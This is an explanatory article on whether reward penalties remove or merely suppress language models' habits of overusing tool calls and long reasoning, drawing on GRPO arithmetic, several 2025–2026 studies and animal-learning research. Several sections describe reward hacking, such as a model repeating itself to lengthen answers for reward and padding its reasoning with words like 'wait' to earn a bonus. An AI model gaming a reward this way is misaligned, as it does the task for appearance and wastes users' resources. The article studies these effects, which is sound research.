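# Penalties on tool calls and reasoning length: do they remove a trained habit or suppress it?

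## What is a step-level habit, and what would count as removing it?

Developers use penalties on tool calls and reasoning length to reduce the unneeded work that large language models do before answering. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer, and the tokens in that working are called reasoning tokens. Many can also use an outside program by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function (such as a search engine or a Python interpreter) and supplies its inputs. Software around the model runs the program and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing from there.

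Both kinds of step help with hard problems, but models take them on easy ones too. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models answer each maths problem 1,024 times without tools, then gave them a Python interpreter. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems it had solved more than 90% of the time without tools.

A step-level habit is a tendency to take a certain kind of intermediate step, such as a search, a re-check or another page of reasoning, whether or not the task needs it. Tool calls or reasoning that don't make a correct answer more likely are overuse. One long answer doesn't show a habit, because the problem may have been hard. The evidence for a habit is how often the model takes the step on problems that don't need it.

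A penalty lowers the training reward for each tool call or reasoning token, or only for those above some limit. Such penalties can sharply reduce the number of calls, but it is much less clear whether training has removed the habit or only suppresses it on tasks that resemble the ones in training.

### How training assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the question through any tool calls to the final answer. The simplest score is an outcome-only reward, which does not depend on the number of steps. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form, which is 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the reference answer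 and 0 otherwise.

Much of the work on overuse trains models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced the algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of rollouts for the same question (64 in their case) and grades each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed.

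Take four rollouts for one question. They make 1, 3, 5 and 0 tool calls, and all but the last reach the correct answer.

| Tool calls | Answer | Outcome-only reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 0.1 per call | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.12 |
| 3 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0.7 | +0.52 |
| 5 | correct | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.07 |
| 0 | wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.57 |

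Under the outcome-only reward, the group mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +0.58, whether it made five calls or one. If the first of the five calls found the answer and the other four only confirmed it, training still makes all five more likely. The reward favors neither five calls nor one.

With the penalty, the group mean drops to 0.525 and the five-call rollout scores 0.5, so training now discourages a correct but wasteful attempt. A slightly smaller penalty of 0.09 per call would have left that rollout just above the mean. With the actual penalty, the rollout's advantage of −0.07 applies to every token, including the call that found the answer, so GRPO in this form cannot single out the wasted calls. It discourages them through comparison over many groups, in which rollouts with fewer wasted calls keep outscoring the others.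 Shao and colleagues also describe a version that scores each reasoning step separately. The failed rollout with no calls does slightly better than before, at −1.57 instead of −1.73. That shift is harmless in this group, but a badly set penalty can end in collapse, where the model stops calling the tool altogether.

Dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all the rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A penalty on tool calls takes this effect further. Suppose all four rollouts are correct and make 0, 1, 1 and 2 calls. With outcome-only rewards, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty, the rewards differ only because of the call counts, and the division gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 0.01 per call.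 On easy questions, a small penalty therefore discourages calls about as strongly as a large one, and most overuse is likely to occur on easy questions.

These numbers are never part of the model's input. Training software computes the reward after the rollout ends, and the reward affects the model only by changing its weights. After training there is no reward, so a tool call carries no penalty unless someone states one in the prompt. Some developers do something close to this with effort tags, which are words or settings that specify how much work the model should do. Penalty training therefore makes the model call tools less often in certain circumstances, without teaching it to calculate the penalty for each call, and in other circumstances the model may still make calls that such a calculation would rule out.

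### Three explanations of overuse

Zeng and colleagues write down when a tool call is worth making. The best policy for a given reward calls the tool only if

P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) × (extra cost of the call)

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that the reward puts on cost. This describes the policy that would earn the most reward. It is not a sum that the model works out as it writes, but it is a convenient way to see where overuse might come from.

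Under an outcome-only reward, λ is zero, so the right-hand side of the inequality is also zero and an improvement of one in ten thousand is enough to justify a call. Zeng and colleagues call the result rational overuse. A shallow exploit is overuse of this sort: it exists because the reward encourages it or doesn't penalize it, and it fades soon after the reward changes. The inequality accounts only for calls that bring some gain. Calls that bring none survive, as in the four-rollout example, because they occur in rollouts that succeed for other reasons.

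The left-hand side can also be wrong. If the model underestimates what it can do without the tool, or overestimates the tool, the apparent gain from a call can be large when the true gain is zero. This misjudgement could persist even under a reward that penalises calls by the right amount. The main evidence that Zeng and colleagues offer is that call counts hardly varied with how well a model could do unaided. Misjudgement would produce that pattern, but so would a model whose calls didn't depend on any estimate of its own ability.

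The inequality does not cover learned dispositions, in which familiar cues trigger overuse that continues even when it no longer helps. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced something like this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, on 500 factual questions suited to web search and 500 maths problems suited to Python. In one run, they put a meaningless tag, made to look like an entry in a web index, before every factual question. They then measured the difference in the model's search rate between maths problems with and without the tag. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the search rate was 0.9% without the tag and 40.1% with it. Accuracy barely changed (84.4% against 83.0%), so an outcome-only reward would have had little to correct.

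That study used a single training run per condition, so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain. The result also covers only half of the definition. The tag clearly triggered useless calls, but the experiment did not then train the same model under a reward that penalized them, so it does not show how persistent the tendency would have been.

Psychologists test for a similar distinction in animals. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then pairs the pellets with illness, so that the rat no longer wants them, and lets it press again without giving it any. If the rat stops, it was pressing to get the food, and its pressing counts as goal-directed. If it continues, the pressing is a habit, a response that the situation triggers whether or not the rat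 wants the outcome. A shallow exploit resembles the goal-directed pressing, and a learned disposition resembles the habit.

Long practice did not determine whether a rat pressed out of habit or for the food. In one set of experiments, rats still pressed for the food after 66 sessions and roughly a thousand rewarded presses, apparently because the tone that signalled food led to it only half the time. When every tone led to food, the rats formed a habit. If anything similar holds for language models, whether a disposition forms depends on how reliably the cue is paired with reward, and a long training run does not prove that one has formed.

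The three explanations predict different things when something changes.

| | A penalty comes in | The cues change | The model's estimate of its own ability improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow exploit | Overuse fades fast, and returns if further training makes calls free again | Little effect | Little effect, since a free call is still free |
| Learned disposition | Overuse fades slowly, and persists for cues that the penalised tasks did not contain | Overuse follows the cue, even onto tasks where the tool is useless | Little effect |
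| Misjudgement | Needed and unneeded calls fall together, because the model still cannot tell them apart | An effect only where the cue makes a task look harder or easier | Overuse shrinks with no penalty at all |

These are predictions about pure cases, and a real model may well be a mixture. Changing the cues is the easiest of the three experiments to run cleanly, as the tagged maths problems show. Changing a model's estimate of its own ability is much harder. Zeng and colleagues tried it by training on pairs of attempts at the same problem, one with few calls and one with many, and marking the one with fewer calls as better. Overuse fell, but such pairs also teach a simple preference for fewer calls, so the fall does not show that the model's estimate improved.

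### Removal and suppression

Suppose a penalty has worked, and the model now makes almost no unneeded calls on tasks like those it trained on. Research on extinction in animals gives a reason to ask whether the habit is gone. Extinction is the gradual decline of a response that is no longer rewarded, as when a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of conditioning, represents what an animal has learned as the strength of an association, and it predicts that extinction erases the association. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes that prediction as widely accepted to be wrong. In *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning*, Bouton sets out an alternative in which extinction adds new learning that is stored alongside the old, so the signal or action has two meanings, like an ambiguous word.

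Two findings support this view. One is renewal, in which an extinguished response comes back when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened. In the standard experiment, a rat learns the response in context A, loses it in context B, and resumes it when it returns to A. The other is rapid reacquisition, in which the response returns quickly once the reward resumes, as though much of the learning were still in place. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* describes both as critical processes in the return to drug use after abstinence.

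A penalty on tool calls is closer to punishment than to extinction, because a useful call still leads to the correct answer and its reward, minus the penalty. Renewal also occurs after punishment. Bouton and Schepers (2014), in *Renewal after the punishment of free operant behavior*, trained rats to press a lever for food in one context and then gave them foot shocks for pressing in another. The rats stopped pressing completely, but pressing returned strongly when they were put back in the original context.

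But renewal does not always happen. Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) examined 749 changes of person, setting or task among 98 patients in treatment in *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic*. The problem behaviour came back after about 25% of the changes by one criterion and 40% by another. Of the 63 patients whose task changed at least once, 36 showed renewal. Real erasure may also occur in some cases, as *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* notes for learned fear.

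The animal work suggests two tests for a language model. The first is whether the unneeded steps reappear when the model is given tasks, tools or prompts unlike those it had when the penalty applied. The second is how much training it takes to bring the steps back under a reward that doesn't penalise them. The habit has been removed if it stays absent in new contexts and is no easier to retrain than in a model that never had it. It has been suppressed if it is absent where the penalty applied but returns in other contexts or with less training than such a model would need.

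Both tests need careful controls. Bouton reports that habits weaken in a new context even without extinction, and more than goal-directed actions do. A corrected model that makes no unneeded searches on legal questions may not have made them before correction either, so the comparison must include the uncorrected model on the same questions. The retraining test needs a control model that never had the habit but is otherwise as similar as possible. A close match is hard to get, because a model with a history of overuse has also had a lot of practice with the tool, and that skill might make it return to frequent calls sooner. Both tests must also include tasks that require the step. If a model no longer searches for facts it cannot know otherwise, it has lost an ability, and its low call count is poor evidence that the habit is gone.

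This analogy with animal learning is limited. Animals show spontaneous recovery, in which an extinguished response returns simply because time has passed, but a model with fixed weights has no equivalent. Results from rats also don't establish that a neural network keeps an old tendency underneath a new one. They show that a behaviour can disappear completely in one setting while much of the learning remains, so a low call count on the training tasks is weak evidence of removal.

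### Corrective and preventive penalties

A penalty can remove a habit only if it is corrective, meaning that it is introduced after the habit has formed. Zeng and colleagues tested a corrective penalty on models that had already gone through outcome-only training. They continued the training but deducted 0.05 per tool call from the reward for correct answers. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1, and the deduction counted at most 16 calls, for a maximum of 0.8, so a correct rollout always scored higher than a wrong one.

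A preventive penalty is present from the start of training. Yang and colleagues used one in a run that began from the ordinary instruction-tuned model. A second language model judged whether each call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. The trained model had a search rate of 0.2% on GSM8K both with and without the web-index tag. The penalty worked about as well as one could hope as prevention, but this result doesn't show whether it would have removed the association from a model that had already learned it.

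Whether a penalty is corrective or preventive also depends on the habit. Before any further training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never searched the web on maths problems in tests by Yang and colleagues, so penalising web searches during its maths training is preventive. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, the same model made about one Python call per problem on GSM8K questions, most of which it could solve unaided, so penalising Python calls is corrective from the first training step.

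## Why do trained models overuse tools and reasoning?

### Calls on problems that need no tool

Zeng and colleagues recorded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's Python calls on grade-school maths in a survey of sixteen models, which also included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Each model first answered every GSM8K problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model if at least four of its eight answers were right, and as complex otherwise. The model then had eight more attempts with an optional Python interpreter.

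On simple problems, six commercial and frontier models averaged 0.53 tool calls, six open models averaged 0.86, and four models with a history of reinforcement learning on tool use averaged 1.42. The group averages were only 0.05 to 0.15 higher on complex problems. In a separate test where none of the supplied tools was relevant to the question, the commercial and frontier models still made a call about 20% of the time, and the open models did so 37.5% of the time.

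Zeng and colleagues take the gap between 0.86 and 1.42 as a sign that reinforcement learning makes overuse worse. But the gap comes from one model, ReTool-32B, which averaged 3.09 calls. The other three average 0.87, about the same as the open models. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what training does, and the training runs discussed below are better evidence.

Accuracy on simple problems fell in fourteen of the sixteen models once they had the interpreter, but part of this fall is an artefact, because the same eight answers determine both whether a problem counts as simple and its no-tool score. If a model solves a problem exactly half the time, it has about a 64% chance of getting at least four of the eight right, which is enough for the problem to count as simple. In those cases its average score is 61%. Eight new attempts would average 50%, so the score would drop by 11 points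 on average even if the tool had no effect. This regression to the mean also inflates the apparent gain from tools on complex problems.

Recombining the two groups removes the bias because every problem then counts, regardless of how it was sorted. Zeng and colleagues give the group sizes needed to do this for fifteen of the models.

| Model | Change in accuracy with tools, simple problems (points) | Change with tools, all 1,319 problems (points) |
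|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 3 | −11.5 | −2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −16.8 | −9.5 |
| ReTool-32B | −6.3 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | +7.1 | +10.0 |

Thirteen of the fifteen models still do worse with the interpreter, so regression to the mean can't explain the whole effect. The right-hand column combines the interpreter's harm on easy problems with its help on hard ones.

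It is also doubtful that the calls themselves caused the whole drop in accuracy. GPT-5.2 made about 0.1 calls per problem, so at most one attempt in ten contained a call. To lower accuracy by 3.8 points, the calls would have had to make more than a third of those attempts fail, on problems the model otherwise gets right about 95% of the time. Some of the drop probably came from the tool instructions in the prompt.

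### Do calls depend on what the model knows?

The experiment with 1,024 unaided answers per problem mostly avoids the sorting bias, because with that many samples chance moves a problem's score by only a point or two. Zeng and colleagues sorted problems from GSM8K and AIME, a much harder American school competition, into eleven bands by how often the model solved them unaided. Tools helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time and made it less accurate on those it solved more than about 80% of the time.

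Call counts didn't follow that pattern. The models made more calls on problems they got right more than 90% of the time than on problems they usually got wrong. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no call on problems they solved less than 20% of the time.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge what they know. If so, the models must underestimate their ability on problems they nearly always solve and overestimate it on problems they nearly always fail. That is possible, but much the same pattern would appear if the wording of a problem triggered the tool calls, as tags triggered searches in the study by Yang and colleagues.

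The absolute counts should also be treated with caution. Qwen3-8B averages 0.56 tool calls on simple GSM8K problems in the survey. A later comparison by the same researchers reports an average of 2.2 across all of GSM8K, which has too few complex problems to explain the difference.

### What outcome-only training adds

Zeng and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on an outcome-only reward. They followed an earlier recipe called ReTool, first teaching the models from worked examples that included Python calls and then using reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, the 7B model went from 2.2 rounds of tool calls to 6.8, with a cap of 16. They estimated an upper bound on sensible use by sampling 1,024 attempts per problem from each model before reinforcement learning and taking the most calls that a correct answer required. All three models exceeded this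 bound after reinforcement learning.

That bound is stricter than it sounds, because a model that solves harder problems may well need more calls than its weaker predecessor ever used to get an answer right. The 7B model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 10.4% to 40.0% with training, so some of the growth in calls was probably useful.

On easy problems, the results are mixed. On GSM8K, the 7B model's calls rose from 1.5 to 2.2, while the 32B model's fell from 1.0 to 0.5. The 32B model's calls on the 2024 AIME rose from 1.4 to 3.2, so it learned to save its calls for harder problems even though the reward didn't penalize calls. This doesn't fit the claim that outcome-only rewards always encourage overuse, but it is consistent with the four-rollout example, in which the reward didn't depend on the number of calls.

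The next step was the corrective penalty of 0.05 per call, which Zeng and colleagues call a balanced reward.

| Model and test | After outcome-only reward | After balanced reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 92.3% correct, 2.2 calls | 92.4% correct, 0.3 calls |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 40.0%, 4.5 calls | 35.8%, 2.3 calls |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 23.3%, 8.6 calls | 24.2%, 2.5 calls |
| 32B, GSM8K | 94.1%, 0.5 calls | 94.9%, 0.1 calls |
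| 32B, AIME 2024 | 56.9%, 3.2 calls | 59.2%, 1.5 calls |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 54.7%, 4.1 calls | 53.3%, 1.7 calls |

By the paper's figures, tool calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, averaged over the three tests. The abstract describes these as cuts in unnecessary calls, but the figures count all calls. Accuracy barely changed. The largest loss was about four points on the 2024 AIME, or little more than one problem out of thirty.

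So most of the calls were unnecessary, and the models stopped making them once calls were penalized. This is good evidence for a shallow exploit. It also counts against misjudgement as the main cause, which predicts equal cuts in needed and unneeded calls. The 7B model cut its calls by 86% on GSM8K but by only 49% on the harder 2024 AIME. The shallow-exploit explanation also predicts that calls will gradually return if the model is trained further without the penalty, but the experiment didn't test this.

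Zeng and colleagues' other remedy, training on pairs of attempts, was meant to correct misjudgement. It used direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred attempt in each pair more likely and needs no reward. After this training, ReTool-32B made 82.8% fewer tool calls and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B made only 22.7% fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 1 point.

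The often-quoted 82.8% is therefore the better of two results. It also comes from the model that had already been through outcome-only reinforcement learning with tools, so many of the calls the pairs removed may have been ones that the earlier reward did not penalize. One comparison between two models that differ in size and history can't settle this. Neither result strongly supports misjudgement as the cause, since the pairs also teach a preference for fewer calls. A cleaner test would be to train a model only to predict whether it can solve a problem unaided, with no examples of tool use, and then check whether it makes fewer calls.

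### How the training formula lengthens wrong answers

Another possible cause of long reasoning is the loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the model's weights. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but the standard loss divides each token's contribution by the number of tokens in that rollout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) works out the consequences of this division.

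Suppose a wrong rollout has an advantage of −1.73, as in the earlier example. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0173 if the rollout is 100 tokens long and −0.00173 if it is 1,000, so training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as much. For a correct rollout with an advantage of +0.58, the weight per token is +0.0058 at 100 tokens and +0.00058 at 1,000, so training favours the shorter answer. The model therefore learns to write shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

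DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, wrote longer and longer responses as training went on. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may account for some of this growth, which many researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. Their corrected version of GRPO, called Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by length or by the standard deviation. In their comparison, it stopped wrong answers from getting progressively longer and kept reasoning performance intact. They also found division by length in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives.

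It is less clear how much the bias matters in practice. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training sets increase output length until the model can solve most of the questions, because they yield more wrong rollouts. But *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect on GRPO is small because correct and incorrect samples contribute about equally. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm.

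The arithmetic partly supports the sceptical view. The advantages in a GRPO group always add up to zero, so ten wrong rollouts carry no more total weight than the six correct ones in the same group, and having more wrong answers doesn't by itself favour longer responses. The bias should most reliably widen the length gap between right and wrong answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses tend to be longer under GRPO in a small Qwen3 model. This is only weak confirmation, because hard questions produce both longer answers and more mistakes.

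The length bias can't explain the growth in tool calls that Zeng and colleagues found. They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token in a long rollout counts as much as one in a short one.

It is also unclear whether verbosity from this source would fade once the loss was corrected. The Dr. GRPO recipe uses the corrected loss from the start, so it doesn't test this. To find out, researchers would need to take a model that had already grown verbose under the standard loss and continue training it with the corrected one.

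### Rewards that pay for length

Some developers have paid for long reasoning deliberately, in the hope that it would be better reasoning. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried the reward

reward = (response length / maximum length) + correctness

where correctness is +1 or −1. Even the longest wrong answer can't outscore a correct one, so the formula looks safe. In training, responses did get longer, but more of them ran out of room before reaching an answer, and accuracy suffered.

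Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the words "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", which often accompany re-checking. The bonus grew with the number of these words, up to a maximum of one point at twenty words. That was half the difference in reward between a wrong answer and a right one. Responses became longer here too, but this was the only one of their methods for encouraging length that didn't noticeably hurt accuracy. A word count can't distinguish a "wait" that introduced a real check from one added for the bonus.

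Such words may not mean much by themselves. Liu and colleagues found "wait" and "Aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained to produce R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected on its own work more often, but more reflection did not necessarily mean higher accuracy.

Outcome-only rewards don't always lengthen reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B directly from its base version. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but it didn't use words such as "wait" and "recheck" significantly more often, and its responses never grew longer than they were at the start.

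The same base model behaved very differently after Yeo and colleagues first taught it to imitate a stronger model's long reasoning. When it was then trained with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, its responses grew until they hit the 16,000-token limit, and accuracy fell. The two runs differed in other ways, including the length limit, but they suggest that a reward based only on outcomes may extend a habit learned by imitation and have little effect when the model has no such habit. The training recipe that led to more tool calls also began with imitation.

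To control the growth, Yeo and colleagues rewarded short correct answers more than long ones and penalized long wrong answers less than short ones. The smaller penalty was meant to encourage the model to think for longer when it was likely to be wrong. This reward scheme kept length and accuracy much steadier. With enough training, though, their Llama-3.1-8B model learned an easier way to earn the reward, which was to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches.

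When a model can't answer a question, it can raise such a reward only through length, and repeating text is the easiest way to add length. Consistent with this, Yeo and colleagues saw more repetition when training accuracy was low. After they added a penalty for repeated sequences of words, the model reasoned more briefly and did better on benchmarks. The penalty worked best when they applied it directly to the repeated tokens. Ordinary GRPO can't target a penalty per tool call that precisely.

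This repetition is the clearest shallow exploit among the kinds of overuse discussed here. The repeated text adds nothing but increases the reward, and it is most common where the model has the least chance of earning reward in other ways. The evidence that the habit would fade quickly is weaker. Yeo and colleagues compared two runs from the same starting model, one with a repetition penalty throughout and one without it. They showed how to prevent the repetition, but a model that already had the habit might have been harder to change.

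### Does tool use last when nothing pays for it?

A learned disposition should persist after the reward that created it ends. Two recent studies of models that work with images come close to testing this, and their results seem to conflict.

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two stages of 200 steps each. The model could use tools to zoom into an image, rotate or flip it, and draw lines or points on it. The first stage rewarded proper tool use, such as zooming in on the object that a question mentioned. The second rewarded only correct answers in the right format, but the model continued to make about three to five calls per question. A control model trained only for correct answers from the start made about one. Dong and colleagues conclude that the first stage had created a persistent way of reasoning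 with tools rather than temporary reward hacking.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) started with Mini-o3, a model built on the same Qwen base and already trained to zoom in repeatedly. They trained it further on 1,200 questions about spatial relations, such as which way a person in a photograph is facing. Early in this training, the model used the zoom tool in about 20% of rollouts. By step 80 it did so in about 2%, although accuracy had improved and zooming was not penalized.

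Training can punish tool use in some less obvious ways, and Kim and colleagues addressed two of them. They excluded rollouts that exceeded the turn limit from the calculation instead of marking them as failures, and they used DAPO's loss, which doesn't have GRPO's length bias. Tool use also declined with a larger training set of 6,000 questions from another source, falling from about 40% to almost zero. Another agent, with a wider range of tools, also used them less and less when trained on medical images.

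| | Dong and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the later training | Mostly the same image collections as before | New questions about 3D space |
| Length of the later training | 200 steps | Up to 100 steps |
| Tool use | About 3 to 5 calls per question throughout | From 20% of rollouts to 2% |
| Evidence of what tools were worth | Up to 15 points more accuracy than answer-only training | 1.1 points less accuracy if tools were banned throughout |

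The simplest explanation is that the calls in the first study were still helping the model answer correctly. Many of the study's questions concerned documents that were upside down or mirrored, and on these the two-stage model scored 77.3%, compared with 62.6% for the control. An outcome-only reward reinforces calls that produce more correct answers, even without a bonus for using the tool. On the spatial questions, zooming helped very little. When Kim and colleagues added a bonus for correct answers that used the tool, every rollout came to include a call, but accuracy rose only from 59.2% to 59.9%.

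This can't be the whole explanation, because tools didn't help everywhere in the first study. On questions about tables, the two-stage model scored 70.2% and the control 70.6%. Yet the two-stage model combined several tools in most of its work on charts and tables. That looks more like a habit, although Dong and colleagues don't separate the calls that contributed to an answer from those that didn't.

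Familiar cues may also have mattered. The second stage used mostly the same images as the first and added the same instructions to the user's question, so the cues that had prompted tool calls were still there. Mini-o3, by contrast, was trained on a new kind of question. Dong and colleagues report that it averaged 5.5 calls per question during its original training, but early in the new training it used the tool in only about a fifth of rollouts on spatial questions. Much of its tool use had therefore failed to carry over before the new reward could have had much effect.

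How often a model uses tools at the start of training could also matter, because GRPO learns by comparing rollouts for the same question. If a model skips its tools in only one attempt out of fifty, about 28% of groups would include an attempt without tools, assuming 16 rollouts per question, as Dong and colleagues used. Most groups then couldn't be used to compare the two approaches. If the model instead used tools in 20% of attempts, almost every group would contain both. A nearly universal habit may therefore survive because the model so rarely tries anything else. This is a conjecture, since Dong and colleagues don't report how many of their rollouts skipped the tools.

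In the spatial experiments, Kim and colleagues also added a term to the training objective that encouraged varied output. Accuracy reached 62.9%, even though only 3% of rollouts used the tool by the end. With the same term but no tools at any point, accuracy was 57.8%. They argue that early tool use acts as scaffolding, helping the model learn to answer without tools later. If they are right, a preventive penalty could remove calls that do little for the current answer but improve the final model.

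Neither experiment cleanly tests for a learned disposition. The first model would need a second stage made up entirely of questions on which tools are useless, such as questions about upright documents in large print. If it still made three to five calls there after long training, that would be strong evidence of a learned disposition. Mini-o3 would need to be tested again on the visual-search tasks on which it first learned to zoom, the equivalent of putting the rat back in context A. Kim and colleagues measured its accuracy on another spatial benchmark after training, but not how often it zoomed on its original tasks, so the 2% could reflect either removal or suppression.

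## What happens when each tool call is penalised?

### A flat charge

The simplest design takes the same amount off the reward for every call:

reward = correctness − (charge × number of calls)

where correctness is 1 or 0. On questions the model can already solve, this works as intended. The trouble starts with questions it can't solve. Suppose four rollouts all fail, after 0, 2, 4 and 5 calls, and each call costs 0.1. Their rewards are 0, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.5, which GRPO converts into advantages of +1.43, +0.39, −0.65 and −1.17. The rollout that never tried the tool gets by far the largest boost, more than twice the +0.58 that a correct answer earned in the outcome-only example. A smaller charge wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference.

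Collapse can begin when the model learns to give up early on hard questions. It then fails more of them, which produces more groups in which every rollout fails and the one with the fewest tool calls gets the highest reward.

Penalising tool calls only when the answer is correct prevents this. The balanced reward that Zeng and colleagues used does so, which means the four failures would receive equal rewards and the model would learn nothing from the group. Their penalty worked well despite being flat, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many calls a question needs, which most later designs try to add.

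### The cheapest correct attempt as a yardstick

OTC-PO, which Hongru Wang and colleagues proposed in *Acting Less is Reasoning More* (2025), uses the model's own attempts to estimate how many calls a question requires. It compares each rollout's call count with the lowest count among the correct rollouts in the same group. If the correct rollout with the fewest calls made four, four is the standard for that question.

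This standard doesn't require anyone to judge the question's difficulty in advance, but it isn't stable. In *CARE-PO* (2026), Ye, Yao and colleagues point out that it shifts as the model changes, because shorter rollouts lower the minimum. A single lucky guess with no calls also sets the standard at zero for its whole group, so every rollout that made a call counts as wasteful.

Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, quote the original results for a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. On the 2025 AIME, the run with the penalty made 1.1 tool calls per problem, compared with 2.3 for the run without it. Accuracy was 20.0% with the penalty and 23.3% without, a difference of one problem out of thirty.

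Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC-PO and applied it as a corrective penalty to released Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. They tested it on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require web search, file reading and code. Tool calls fell by 39% to 50%, and accuracy rose by less than one percentage point at each size.

They also tested four sets of questions that require facts from two or more documents, and on these the penalty removed too many calls. The 4B model's accuracy on one set, HotpotQA, fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls dropped from 2.9 per question to 0.8, so some of the lost calls must have been useful.

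### Charging less on hard questions

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, keep the cheapest correct rollout as the yardstick but weaken the penalty on questions the model often gets wrong. Their method, EAPO, uses

adjusted reward = [d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)] × reward

where d is the share of the group's rollouts that fail and "extra calls" counts those beyond the cheapest correct rollout. If every rollout solves the question, two extra calls cut the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 0.14. If half of them fail, the reward is 0.57, and if nine in ten fail it is 0.91. A wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it made.

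The multiplier also shrinks the −1 score for a badly formatted answer, so on an easy question, the formula as written penalises a malformed rollout less if it made more calls.

EAPO also changes the prompt and disables tools for at least two of the sixteen rollouts for each question. GRPO can then compare rollouts with and without tools, even if the model would otherwise almost always use them.

The models had Python and a Wikipedia search engine. They were first trained to imitate about 10,000 worked examples, then trained by reinforcement learning with the penalty on from the first step. So the penalty was preventive for any calls that reinforcement learning would have added, but corrective for calls that the models already made. The same is true of AdaTIR and HDPO, described below.

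| Model | Five maths tests, GRPO | Five maths tests, EAPO | Four search tests, GRPO | Four search tests, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.7%, 1.13 calls | 55.0%, 0.97 calls | 36.3, 2.54 calls | 42.9, 2.01 calls |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2%, 0.96 calls | 63.5%, 0.99 calls | 46.8, 2.87 calls | 51.6, 2.08 calls |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3%, 1.11 calls | 55.1%, 0.99 calls | 48.7, 3.04 calls | 52.2, 2.11 calls |

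The search scores are F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The penalty isn't responsible for all of the improvement, because EAPO also gives more weight to certain tokens according to how confident the model was in them. Without that weighting, the 7B model's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems dropped from 90.0% to 86.6%.

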